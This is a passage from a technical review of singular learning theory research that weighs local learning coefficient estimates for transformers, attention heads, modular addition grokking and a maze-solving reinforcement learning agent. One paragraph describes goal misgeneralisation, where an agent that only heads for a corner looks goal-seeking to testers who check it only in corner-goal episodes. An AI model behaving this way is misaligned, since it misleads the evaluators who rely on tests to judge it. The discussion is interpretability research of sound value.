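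Counting boundaries also favours the LLC, because Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC curve to define them. The Hessian has a turning point at step 20,000, close to step 23,000, when the gain from later examples stopped growing, but the LLC curve has no boundary there. If they had defined the stages by curvature, they could have matched a boundary at step 20,000 to a change in behaviour too.

### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

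In the experiment above, the network never sees the same task twice. Allan Raventós and colleagues, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), instead fixed a set of M tasks in advance and drew every training sequence from one of them. Ridge regression is then no longer the best predictor for the training data. A specialised predictor does better by averaging the M tasks, giving task tₘ a weight proportional to

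exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

so that tasks that fit the examples count most. It performs poorly on new tasks, whereas ridge regression handles them well. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers learn the specialised solution when M is small and approximate ridge regression when M is above a threshold.

For intermediate M, a network first approaches ridge regression and then moves away from it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call this the transient ridge phenomenon in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on eight-dimensional tasks for 150,000 steps, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768 and one run with unlimited tasks. All networks started from the same weights, and each larger set of tasks contained the smaller ones.

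In networks trained on between 16 and 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks specialised. The rise began at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. Networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed near ridge regression to the end of training. Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and LLC.

| Number of tasks | Loss of specialised solution, compared with ridge | LLC of specialised solution, compared with ridge | Expected path |
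|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower | Much lower | Straight to the specialised solution |
| Intermediate | Lower | Higher | Ridge first, then the specialised solution |
| High | Slightly lower | Much higher | Ridge until the end of training |

Earlier papers had reported these three patterns of behaviour, so the new evidence comes from the loss and LLC values. The gap in loss did shrink as M grew. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLCs at each network's final weights, because the LLC depends on a network's parameters and the two ideal predictors have none. For small M, the estimate rose with M and passed the ridge value at about the point where transience begins. This supports the distinction between the first two rows of the table.

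The rest of the evidence is weaker. The estimated LLC of the specialised solution stopped rising once M exceeded 32, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suggest the networks may implement that solution only partially. The shrinking gap in loss could still explain why specialisation takes longer with more tasks, since the critical sample size depends on the ratio of the LLC difference to the loss difference. No network reached the specialised solution for large M, so its LLC in the last row is unmeasured.

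The sampler settings were good by the standards of this field, with a τr² of 3,000. However, the sampling chains had not fully settled at the final checkpoints of the runs with few tasks, which represent the specialised solution. If the sampled loss was still rising there, the estimates are too low, and the true crossing may come at a smaller M.

Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC throughout training. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the estimate spiked near the step where the network began to move away from ridge regression, as the explanation requires. For larger intermediate values, the spike was faint or absent. The estimate also fell late in training for all the networks, which may have hidden the spike. This fall was perhaps due to a collapse of weights like the one in LR3 and LR4.

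The threshold is also hard to explain, because in the theory the specialised solution should eventually be preferred for every finite M. Carroll and colleagues consider four possible explanations but reach no conclusion: limited network capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change late in training, and a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. More training may not be enough, since Raventós and colleagues found similar learning curves in small transformers trained for 500,000 steps and for two million.

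### Other explanations of the same transition

A trade-off between loss and complexity can explain the transition without the LLC. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured a predictor's complexity by how far standard compression programs could shrink its code and data. They modelled a network's output as a weighted average of the general and the specialised predictor, with weights that depend on loss, complexity and training time. With three fitted parameters, the model predicted the transformers' outputs in linear regression with a mean R² of 0.97. The model also predicts that even networks trained on many tasks move slowly towards specialisation, which they observed in a simpler problem. These results give stronger quantitative support for the trade-off than Carroll and colleagues could, but they do not show that the LLC is the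 right measure of complexity.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, propose that the general solution is an unfinished version of the specialised one. They studied kernel regression, which combines fixed features and cannot form circuits. As the data increase, it first learns the average task, much as the transformer does in LR1. It then learns a cubic function of the sequence that approximates ridge regression. This step depends only on the mean and covariance of the training tasks. Finally, it learns higher-degree terms, which depend on finer statistics of the training tasks and pull its predictions towards those tasks. Simple networks with fixed random features went through the same three phases.

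To test this on transformers, they kept the number of tasks at 256 and changed only how the tasks were distributed. When they removed the tasks' fourth-order statistics, the network kept the general solution throughout training. When they reduced those statistics to 30%, it specialised later than usual. The number of tasks therefore cannot by itself determine when a network specialises. The best achievable losses differed only slightly between these sets of tasks, so Carroll and colleagues' explanation would hold only if the specialised solution had a higher LLC when the fourth-order statistics were absent. Estimating the LLC of networks that had specialised on each set could test this.

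## Attention heads measured one at a time, and a circuit found this way

The LLC estimates for the two transformers describe each network as a whole, so they show when something changed but not where. In their follow-up on the two-layer language model, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of each of the 16 attention heads separately, on several kinds of text. They used these estimates to sort the heads into types, to predict what one head specialises in, and to look for previously undescribed coordination between layers. That search is the main case in which LLC estimates came before an explanation of the mechanism.

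### Freezing weights and changing the data

Wang and colleagues refine the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined LLC holds most of the network fixed and considers changes to one component only. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on data other than the training distribution. One definition covers both. Split the parameters at a checkpoint into v*, the weights of the chosen component, and u*, all the others, and write L′ for the population loss on the chosen data. V(ε) is the volume of settings v near v* for which L′(u*, v) differs from L′(u*, v*) by less than ε. The refined LLC is

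λ = lim log₂[V(ε) / V(ε/2)] as ε → 0,

which is the same volume exponent as before, but in the component's weights alone. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues run SGLD and discard the part of each step that would move any other weights. The batches and the recorded losses come from the chosen data. A single head has about 33,000 weights, or 1% of the network.

The refined LLCs of a network's parts need not add up to the LLC of the whole. In the earlier example (u + v)², the LLC is 1/2. If we freeze u, it can no longer offset a change in v, so v alone also has an LLC of 1/2. The same is true of u if we freeze v. Similarly, the estimate for one head leaves out any freedom that depends on another head changing with it.

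Changing the data departs further from the theory's assumptions, because a network trained on mixed text is usually not at a minimum of the loss on code, even at the end of training. Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 200. With these settings, a pure slope would lower a head's estimate by 4.5 times the squared length of the gradient over its weights, according to Cai's formula. They also averaged over all 200 steps of each chain, including the initial climb, which lowers the estimates further. They acknowledge that their checkpoints are unlikely to be minima and, as is usual with this estimator, rely only on the order of the estimates.

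Wang and colleagues first changed the data while leaving all the network's weights free to move. Children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and text in French or Spanish all gave curves of nearly the same shape as the original, only higher or lower, but code did not. However, the fall in LM3 flattened out on many of these datasets, and on the others it ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. They attribute these differences to a slight increase in nβ rather than to the data. If they are right, a small change to the sampler can move a stage boundary by 1,000 steps.

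### Sorting heads by their curves

Wang and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer. They classified each head by its behaviour at the end of training.

| Type | First layer | Second layer | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | none | Attends strongly to the token before |
| Current-token | 0:5 | none | Attends strongly to the current token |
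| Induction | none | 1:6, 1:7 | Attends to what followed an earlier occurrence |
| Multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | 1:0 to 1:5 | All other heads |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four, which need not be adjacent, as in "prevent ... from". To find each head's role, Wang and colleagues ablated it and searched 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. A program then checked whether each token completed a repeated sequence, a pair such as two brackets, a phrase with a gap, or an n-gram. They compiled some of the phrases by inspecting the affected tokens. The n-gram test was lenient, since it required only that the same short sequence appear twice among a head's affected tokens. Eleven of the 16 heads were classified as multigram heads, but this classification is more useful for ruling out other roles than for explaining how the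 heads work.

Wang and colleagues then grouped the heads in each layer, without using the types, by how their LLC estimates on ordinary text and on code changed over training. K-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar curves in the same group, reproduced the types exactly with three groups in the first layer and two in the second. A random division into groups of the same sizes would have a 1 in 168 chance of matching the types in the first layer and a 1 in 28 chance in the second. The match is less impressive than these odds suggest, because they chose the number of groups by eye. They also tried three other algorithms. With the same numbers of groups, two of the four reproduced the types in the first layer and three in the second.

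They repeated the analysis on three more networks that differed only in the random seed, using groups fitted to the first network. The two-group division separated the induction heads from the other second-layer heads in all three networks, but the three-group division matched the first-layer types in only one. The evidence for clustering therefore comes from four small networks with the same architecture, and is much stronger for induction heads than for the first-layer types.

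Among the multigram heads, those with higher final estimates had more distinct multigrams among their 1,000 affected tokens, with an r² of 0.78 in the first layer and 0.81 in the second. Induction heads and the main bracket-matching head, which follow short rules, had lower estimates than most other heads in their layer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weight-refined LLC agrees with an intuitive idea of how long it would take to describe a head's behaviour. The correlations use only five heads in one layer and six in the other. The count covers only a head's largest effects, so a head that has learned many phrases but affects a few of them most strongly would appear simple.

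### Two induction heads on code

Induction should be useful in code, which repeats variable names and syntax, but many multigrams from ordinary prose are rare there. Wang and colleagues therefore expected induction heads to have higher estimates on code than on the training data, and multigram heads to have lower ones. Both expectations held in the second layer. The two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on the training data at the end of training, but head 1:6 had a significantly higher estimate than 1:7 on code. This led Wang and colleagues to predict that 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition common in code.

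To check this, Wang and colleagues looked at the tokens in ordinary training text whose predictions worsened most when they ablated each head. The examples for 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 were closer to natural language. This supports the prediction, but they give examples and don't count how often each kind of pattern occurred. The prediction also followed fairly closely from the measurement, since a high estimate on code already means that disturbing the head's weights harms predictions on code, and ablation disturbs the same head more. The check could still have failed, because the examples came from the general training text.

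The estimates also suggested that the two heads formed at different times. On code, the curve for 1:6 peaked several thousand steps after the curve for 1:7. To test this, Wang and colleagues ablated one head at a time and tracked the in-context learning score, which then depends mainly on the other head. The drop in the score coincided with the peak for 1:6 when 1:7 was ablated, and with the peak for 1:7 when 1:6 was ablated. When they estimated the LLC of both heads' weights together, the peak coincided with the end of the drop in the ordinary score. The whole-network curve had shown induction forming in a single stage, LM4, without distinguishing the two heads.

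The conference version of the paper added a test on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. In one layer, the model's only previous-token head was the one whose estimates on code and ordinary text differed most from the pattern of the other heads. In the next layer, the heads with relatively high estimates on code were induction heads, with one exception. Wang and colleagues confirmed both identifications with attention scores. The test is a useful check on a network they had not trained themselves, although they already knew how to recognise this circuit.

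### The search for a multigram circuit

The search began from the point around LM3 where the two-layer network stops behaving like a one-layer model. A single head can predict some simple multigrams, but more complex ones may require heads in different layers to work together. Wang and colleagues expected any such coordination to emerge around this point and thought it might displace simpler multigrams the heads had already learned.

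To test this, they needed to measure how much each head contributes to predicting simple multigrams. They replaced the usual loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the two-layer network's predicted probabilities are from those of a trained one-layer transformer. A head's LLC estimate on this loss should reflect how much the head contributes to predictions that a one-layer model can also make.

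Early in training, these estimates were similar to those on ordinary text, but the two began to diverge around LM3. The new estimates started to fall for the first-layer multigram heads while still rising for those in the second layer. Relative to ordinary text, the largest decreases were in the previous-token, current-token and induction heads and the first-layer multigram heads. The decrease was easy to explain for the first three types, which had helped to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 and later took on other roles. It was surprising for the first-layer multigram heads, because ablation indicated that they mainly helped to predict multigrams throughout training.

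Wang and colleagues hypothesised that these heads were losing some simple multigrams and starting to pass information to multigram heads in the second layer. They checked this in three ways.

They first compared the tokens most affected by ablation at steps 8,500 and 50,000. At the earlier step, head 0:7 helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the later step, these had dropped out of its most affected tokens, many of which now involved closing brackets and quotation marks, as they did for head 1:5. Some multigrams seemed to move between layers. Phrases such as "years ago" depended on head 0:0 at first and on 1:0 later, while 0:0 kept only the "ago" that completes words such as "Santiago". These cases fit the hypothesis well, but there are few of them, and a head may still have a pattern that has dropped out of its top 1,000 tokens.

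The second check was path patching, which tests one connection between components while leaving the others intact. Wang and colleagues ablated the first-layer multigram heads and recorded the resulting output of head 1:5, which specialises in matching brackets. They then ran the network normally, but replaced 1:5's output with the recorded one. Any change in the predictions must come from what 1:5 receives from those heads. On synthetic sentences with a quotation inside parentheses, patching raised the loss, starting at about the point in training they had predicted. On sentences with plain parentheses, it worsened predictions during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. The connection therefore seems to matter most for nested brackets, where the network must close the quotation before the parenthesis.

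The third check was the K-composition score, a composition score that concerns where the later head attends. It is

‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖),

where W_OV is the matrix by which the earlier head writes its output, W_QK is the matrix that determines the later head's attention, and each norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. After falling during LM2, the scores between the multigram heads of the two layers began to rise together in LM4. Over the same period, the scores between first-layer multigram heads and induction heads began to fall. Wang and colleagues call this pattern of coordination the multigram circuit. As far as they know, it is the first circuit for nested brackets that anyone has found in a transformer trained on natural language.

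The evidence is too narrow to support Hoogland's claim, in the podcast interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), that the circuit seems "every bit as fundamental as the induction circuit". Wang and colleagues used path patching to test the input to one second-layer head on one kind of task, and they report path patching and composition scores only for the original network. They do not give an algorithm for how the heads match nested brackets, and they do not fully understand the current-token head, whose composition with the second-layer multigram heads rises sharply near the end of LM4 and then falls. Hoogland also said in the interview that "we still don't fully understand this model".

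The additional seeds give partial support. In some, the whole-network LLC estimate never fell, so they had no LM3, although Hoogland and colleagues found that stage in all five of their runs. In every seed, however, the estimates for the multigram heads began to fall after LM2. That fall is therefore more consistent across networks than LM3, the stage in which Wang and colleagues first looked for it.

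The fall in the estimates that prompted the hypothesis may have another explanation. Once the two-layer network moves away from the one-layer reference, it is no longer near a minimum of the loss that compares them. The gradient of that loss may then grow, which would lower the estimates even if the heads had lost no information about simple multigrams. Measuring the gradient for each head would show whether this effect is large enough to matter. It would not affect the evidence for the circuit, which comes from path patching and composition scores and does not use the LLC.

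### Would other measures have pointed to the same heads?

Wang and colleagues compared the refined LLC with three statistics of the Hessian or the closely related Fisher information matrix. The Hessian trace was the most successful. For the whole network, it showed the boundaries at the ends of LM1 and LM3 but not the one between LM2 and LM3, and it kept rising after LM4, when the LLC estimate had nearly levelled off. For individual heads, it partly separated the types, but the second-layer head 1:6 could plausibly be grouped with the multigram heads. On code, the Hessian trace was too noisy to interpret. The Fisher trace gave a similar but noisier curve for the whole network.

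The third statistic, the Hessian's approximate rank, counts the eigenvalues above a threshold. Two ways of setting the threshold gave about 8,300 and 21,900, and Wang and colleagues consider the result inconclusive. At a minimum of the loss, the LLC is at least half the Hessian's true rank, so even the smaller count would imply an LLC above 4,000. Their LLC estimates for the whole network stayed below about 200, so the rank counts, the LLC estimates, or both must be far off in absolute terms.

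They also tracked how much the loss rose when they ablated each head by replacing its output with zero, its average, or its output on another text. These scores also separated several types of head, and they were better than the refined LLC at showing that head 0:0 behaved unusually for much of training, when it attended mainly to spaces. The LLC estimates distinguished head 1:6 and the current-token head more clearly, but ablation generally takes less computation.

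Wang and colleagues ranked the heads at the end of training. The LLC estimate and ablation with outputs from another text gave very similar orders, and the Hessian trace gave a similar one. They argue that agreement with the Hessian is informative because the two methods use different information, so their errors are unlikely to coincide. But τr² is only 0.15 with these sampler settings, so by the quadratic formula the LLC estimate is nearly proportional to the trace unless curvatures approach about 7. The two measures should therefore agree even if neither reveals much about degeneracy. Hoogland told Filan that several other techniques could probably also cluster the heads by their development.

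In Hoogland's account, the first sign of the multigram circuit was the fall in the first-layer LLC estimates, which suggested that information was moving between layers and led to the ablations. The estimates helped direct the search and drew attention to heads that had looked unremarkable under ablation. But Wang and colleagues chose the one-layer reference because they already knew what one-layer models cannot do, and they were already looking for coordination around LM3. The Hessian traces of the first-layer multigram heads also peak near the end of LM2 or LM3. Composition scores for all 64 pairs of first-layer and second-layer heads require no sampling, and Hoogland and colleagues had already used such scores to follow the induction circuit. Someone who had plotted them for every pair might have found the multigram circuit without estimating the LLC.

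## Modular addition and a maze agent

For the language and regression transformers, researchers first divided training into stages and then looked for what the network had learned in each. Two other tasks allow a stricter check because researchers already knew which solutions a network might learn. One is addition modulo a prime number, where a network can memorise the answers or compute them. The other is a maze, where an agent can head for a corner or for its goal.

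The theory also predicts that the LLC will move in opposite directions in the two tasks. Memorising and computing networks fit the training data about equally well, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC, and the estimate should fall when a network switches from memorising to computing. The maze agent scores better with each change of policy, so its LLC should rise. An estimate that drifted one way throughout training would match only one of these predictions.

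### Grokking and the first measurements

In addition modulo p, the network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must return the remainder of a + b after division by p. It trains on some of the p² possible pairs. Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks soon answer correctly on all the training pairs but fail on the others, and that accuracy on the others jumps after much longer training. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues then reverse-engineered a transformer that had learned modular addition. It represented a and b as angles and combined them with trigonometric identities, which works for any pair of numbers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that seemingly different networks share one abstract algorithm for the task.

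*Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023), a two-day hackathon project, compared LLC estimates for networks trained on modular addition and networks of the same architecture trained on a random table that a network can only memorise. The estimate was close to 8p for the networks that had learned addition, and close to 0.8p² (the number of training examples) plus a constant for the memorising networks. At p = 25, 8p is 200 and 0.8p² is 500, so the memorising networks had the higher estimate, as the theory requires. Panickssery and Vaintrob trusted the quadratic pattern only up to about p = 25.

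The value of 8p is twice what they had calculated for a network with a single addition circuit. They suggest that the networks need at least two circuits at once. But the post defines the coefficient as twice the exponent λ, so if the estimates follow the usual definition, which is λ itself, the gap is fourfold. At p = 53, the estimates differed by only about 10% among networks that had learned between four and seven circuits. Networks with three times as many parameters had only slightly higher estimates.

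Panickssery and Vaintrob also tracked the estimate during training. They restricted the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient at the checkpoint so that it would not drift towards lower loss. They report that the estimate reflected the change from memorising to generalising, although it used only training data. A reader commenting on the post could not find that point on the curve. The estimate did begin to rise more steeply there, but the reader thought the falling training loss could explain this. The networks generalised early, so the effect of generalisation is hard to separate from that of the falling loss.

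### An exact coefficient for quadratic networks

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, chose a network simple enough for them to derive its LLC. It has d inputs, p outputs and one hidden layer of K units without biases, and each unit squares the weighted sum of its inputs. At a solution that meets their conditions, the LLC is

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

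Each hidden unit has d incoming and p outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the function unchanged, so each unit has one free direction. The other d + p − 1 directions contribute 1/2 each to the LLC. The smallest example, with one unit, two inputs and one output, computes v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)². It has three weights, but one direction is free, so its LLC is 1 instead of 3/2.

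The formula assumes squared-error loss and a network that reproduces the true function exactly. Every unit must have nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, no unit's squared sum may be a linear combination of the others', and changes to different units must not cancel. Each output depends on the weights only through a symmetric d-by-d matrix, so the p outputs together depend on pd(d + 1)/2 independent numbers. The network must be narrow enough that K(d + p − 1) does not exceed this total. Beyond that width, adding units leaves the LLC at pd(d + 1)/4.

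For modular addition, the network has one input for each possible value of a and one for each value of b, so d = 2p and the formula gives an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2. This is 80,896 for the main experiment, which uses p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units. Half the parameter count is 81,408, so the formula describes a solution with almost no degeneracy beyond the rescaling of each unit.

The second layer can fit the training data quickly while the first hardly changes, so Cullen and colleagues model memorisation by treating the first layer as frozen at its random starting values. The LLC of the second layer then lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or about 2,783 and 27,136 in the main experiment.

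These values contradict their account of grokking, in which the network moves from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower LLC. By the formulas, the generalising solution has at least three times the LLC of the memorising one. Cullen and colleagues call 80,896 a generic reference value and say that a trained network may effectively use fewer units. It would have to use no more than about a third of its units to get below even the upper bound for memorisation. The comparison is also uneven, because freezing the first layer leaves out its weights, and the memorising solution could have a higher LLC in the full network.

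The formula also counts changes to the matrices that do not affect the network's output on any input the task allows. The inputs occur in only p² combinations, so a complete table of the network's outputs has p³ entries, or 148,877. If the LLC is half the number of independent constraints, as the derivation assumes, it cannot exceed half the number of entries, about 74,400, but the formula gives a higher value. For the 40% of pairs in the training set, the limit is about 29,800. The exact results therefore do not establish which solution has the lower LLC, and the case for the predicted order depends on the estimates.

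### The LLC estimate as a network groks

Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC estimate in 100 runs with different random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on held-out pairs climbed sharply. They found similar curves with other primes, hidden-layer widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. Higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak of the estimate, which fits the link Lau and colleagues had found between learning rate and LLC in an image classifier.

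The estimate falls while training loss stays nearly constant, as the theory predicts if the generalising solution is the more degenerate one. But as with the falls in the regression transformer, the free energy formula does not explain why training reached the less degenerate solution first.

As the formula predicts, the estimate at the end of training grew in proportion to both p and the number of hidden units. But half the parameter count, 3pK/2, also grows this way and differs from the formula by less than 1%, so these results cannot distinguish the formula from a plain count of weights. They also conflict with the 2023 measurements, in which network size made little difference. Cullen and colleagues infer that a wider network is not just a small solution with idle units added. That may be true of quadratic networks, but the two projects also used different architectures and sampler settings,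 which could explain the conflict.

The formula and the estimate cannot be compared in absolute terms. When Cullen and colleagues changed only the sampler's tether and step size, the estimate for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude, so they kept the settings fixed across runs and relied on relative values. Published values from different projects are not on a common scale, even for the same task. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also estimated the LLC for addition modulo 53, but its settings give a τr² of 0.4, compared with 6 for Cullen and colleagues.

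Held-out accuracy already shows when a network generalises, so the LLC estimate helps with timing only when there is no held-out data. It is informative then because it changes while training accuracy is flat. However, the trace of the Hessian also needs only training data, and it followed the LLC estimate closely until the end of the transition. Both peaked before the network generalised, but Cullen and colleagues did not use either peak to predict when a new run would generalise.

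The two measures diverged only after both accuracies had levelled off, when the LLC estimate kept falling towards a plateau and the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as further simplification under weight decay, in which some directions in parameter space become free and the loss becomes steeper along the rest. Neither accuracy curve shows this late change, so it is the clearest candidate for information that only the LLC provides. Nanda and colleagues devised measures that track how the addition circuit forms, and applying them to this period could show whether the network also changes internally.

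### From loss to regret

The maze agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its weights to get more reward. Singular learning theory doesn't apply directly, because the agent has no correct answers to predict and its own actions determine which data it sees. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues replace the loss with the regret G(w), the highest achievable expected reward minus the expected reward of an agent with weights w.

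Each data point is a trajectory, the full sequence of what the agent saw and did in one episode. The posterior is proportional to

exp(−n Gₙ(w)) · φ(w),

where Gₙ(w) estimates the regret from n trajectories. Treating the exponential of minus a cost as a probability is an established approach in control theory. Because agents with other weights may have produced the trajectories, Elliott and colleagues reweight each one by how much more likely the agent with weights w would be to produce it. The environment's own probabilities cancel in this ratio, which leaves only the probabilities of the actions. For example, suppose that the original agent made two moves with probability 0.5 each and the new agent would make them with probability 0.9 each. The trajectory then counts 0.81/0.25 = 3.24 times.

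They prove that the free energy formula still holds to leading order for this posterior, with regret in place of the loss and λ as the volume exponent of the regret. The posterior should therefore move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret as data accumulate.

The proof requires that no possible trajectory earns more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic, as the maze is, and the network can represent an optimal policy. Edmund Lau found an error in the original form of this assumption, and a later version of the paper corrects it. That version also requires a bound on the variance of the regret estimate at policies that are only locally optimal, such as the maze agent's intermediate policies. This bound must be checked case by case. The network also gives every move a probability above zero,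 so it can approach an optimal policy but never reach one. The theorem is therefore an idealisation of the experiment, and like the original theory, it describes a posterior, not gradient descent.

### Three policies in a small maze

The maze is an open grid of 11 by 11 cells with walls around the edge. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and receives a reward for reaching the goal. Each additional step multiplies the reward by a discount factor, which was 0.98 in the main experiment. The goal is in the top-left corner in some episodes and at a random position in the others. The main experiment used random positions in 60% of episodes, so the goal was in the corner about 40% of the time, although the paper also gives this figure as about a third. The agent and goal have only 14,520 possible arrangements, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly.

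A convolutional network trained on this task from 25 random seeds typically passed through three policies, with long plateaus and quick changes between them.

| Policy | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the goal is | 28 | 6 |
| Corner | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the goal if possible | 126 | 47 |
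| Goal | Takes a shortest path to the goal | 329 | 85 |

Elliott and colleagues identified the policies by comparing the agent's action probabilities with those of each ideal policy, without using the LLC. This avoids the circular reasoning of defining stages by the LLC curve and then matching developments to those stages. At each change of policy, regret fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose sharply, as they had predicted.

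The corner policy shows why this matters for AI safety. An agent that has learned only this policy reaches the goal whenever the goal is in the corner, so someone who tested it only in such episodes would think it had learned to seek the goal. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. When the goal is always in the corner during training, agents never learn to seek it elsewhere. According to the free energy formula, such a simple policy can remain preferable for a long time even when some training episodes penalise it.

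The sequence of policies depends on the settings. Elliott and colleagues chose the main experiment's settings because these produced both transitions in the largest share of runs. With a discount factor of 0.99 and random goals in 60% or 70% of episodes, the agent went straight from the up-left policy to the goal policy.

The timing of the first transition only partly fits the theory. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the penalty for wasted steps, and so the incentive to leave the up-left policy, and the transition did come later. According to Elliott and colleagues, a higher share of random goals should increase that incentive. But in the equation they fitted to their runs, going from 40% to 60% random goals delays the transition by about 140 training steps. The theory doesn't predict training times, but a larger improvement in regret should make the posterior jump earlier.

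Estimating the coefficient for one checkpoint took about five GPU hours, compared with three for a whole training run on a slightly older GPU. Sampling is also harder with the regret than with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, which can increase without limit. The regret cannot exceed the total available reward, so if the sampler strays too far, the agent behaves almost at random and the regret provides little information about the sampler's position.

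The LLC estimate adds little to what the regret curve shows about the transitions, since the two change together. Elliott and colleagues tested whether the estimate was a linear function of the regret. In the 23 runs with all three policies, the estimate changed at a different rate relative to the regret in the two transitions, and the difference was too consistent to be chance. This rules out a linear relationship, but not a curved one in which the estimate rises as the regret falls.

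After the last transition, the LLC estimate gradually fell in every run, even though the agent kept to the goal policy and the regret barely changed. The overall size of the weights increased steadily throughout training, so it cannot explain both the estimate's rises and its later fall. Elliott and colleagues think the network was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. They propose estimating the LLC of individual layers to look for internal changes that do not show in the agent's behaviour.

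### States on which two policies perform alike

Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC with the goal always in the corner, for agents that had also trained with goals elsewhere. The corner policy and the goal policy are both optimal on these states, so regret does not distinguish them. But the LLC curve often spiked or suddenly changed slope when an agent switched from one policy to the other. The abstract of the paper's January version presents this as a sign that the LLC captures changes in the agent's algorithm and not just in its performance. A later version describes the result in an appendix and notes that these estimates varied much more, within and between runs, than those made on the full range of goal positions.

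An agent can change how often it moves up rather than left without affecting its regret, because from most cells both moves are on a shortest path to the corner. The weights also change quickly during a transition, which may make the agent's behaviour on corner states temporarily more fragile. Either effect could produce a spike without a change in the agent's algorithm, in the usual sense of the word. Comparing the action probabilities on these states before and after the transition would test the first explanation.

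Whatever the cause, this is the best example in either task of the LLC adding information to a performance curve. Someone who could test the agent only with the goal in the corner would see no change in regret but might see one in the LLC estimate. Here the regret over all goal positions clearly shows the transition, so evaluators didn't need the estimate to find it. The estimate would be more useful where evaluators cannot produce the situations in which two policies differ. They would then need to know how often the estimate spikes when the policy has not changed, and the high variance makes false alarms likely.

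## Susceptibilities and influence functions

An LLC estimate reduces thousands of sampled losses to a single average. The same samples also show which losses rise and fall together. Since 2025, researchers have used this to compute susceptibilities, which connect a component of a network with a kind of data, and Bayesian influence functions, which connect one piece of data with another. They have checked both against known circuits, as they did with the LLC. They have also used susceptibilities to choose new training data and then checked whether a different structure formed, which is a harder test than observing that two changes happen at the same time.

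### A response to a shift in the data

In physics, a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly it magnetises in a weak magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, replaced the field with a small change in the training data. Suppose we swap a small share h of the training distribution for other data, such as code. The population loss L(w) becomes L(w) + h·ΔL(w), where ΔL is the loss on code minus the loss on the original data. The tempered posterior shifts, and so does the average of any quantity φ(w) that we compute from its samples. The susceptibility of φ is the rate of that change, divided by nβ:

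χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0.

The swap multiplies the posterior density by exp(−nβh·ΔL), which for small h is about 1 − nβh·ΔL. The average of φ therefore changes by −nβh times the covariance of φ and ΔL, which gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

Computing the susceptibility requires only samples from the original posterior, with no retraining on code. Baker and colleagues set φ to the rise in loss when only one component's weights move, which is also used to estimate the refined LLC. The susceptibility is then roughly the rate at which that component's refined LLC changes as the data shift.

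In a simple example, a network has two components, A and B, with one weight each, a and b. The excess loss is ½(a² + b²) on the training data and 1.5a² on code, so B has no effect on the loss on code. Then ΔL is a² − ½b². With nβ = 10 and no tether, each weight has variance 0.1, and a² and b² each have variance 0.02. The susceptibility is −½ × 0.02 = −0.01 for A and +¼ × 0.02 = +0.005 for B. Adding code to the training data narrows the range over which a can move and widens the range for b.

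Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that a component "expresses" the data, or helps to predict them, and a positive value as a sign that it "suppresses" them. Component B shows that the second interpretation can be wrong. It does nothing to oppose code, but its value for code is positive because it matters less for code than for the training data on average. Standardising the values, as Baker and colleagues do, does not solve this, because it also compares each value with an average.

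Their estimator also differs from the plain covariance, which is an average of products minus a product of averages. For the product of averages, they multiply the component's average rise in loss, sampled with all other weights frozen, by an average of ΔL sampled with every weight free. In the example, this changes the readings to −0.0125 and +0.010. The average of ΔL is the same for every component, so it adds the same pattern to each component's readings, differing only in scale.

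### Known attention heads as the standard

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They computed each attention head's susceptibility to single tokens in context, using 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, and extracted the principal components for each layer.

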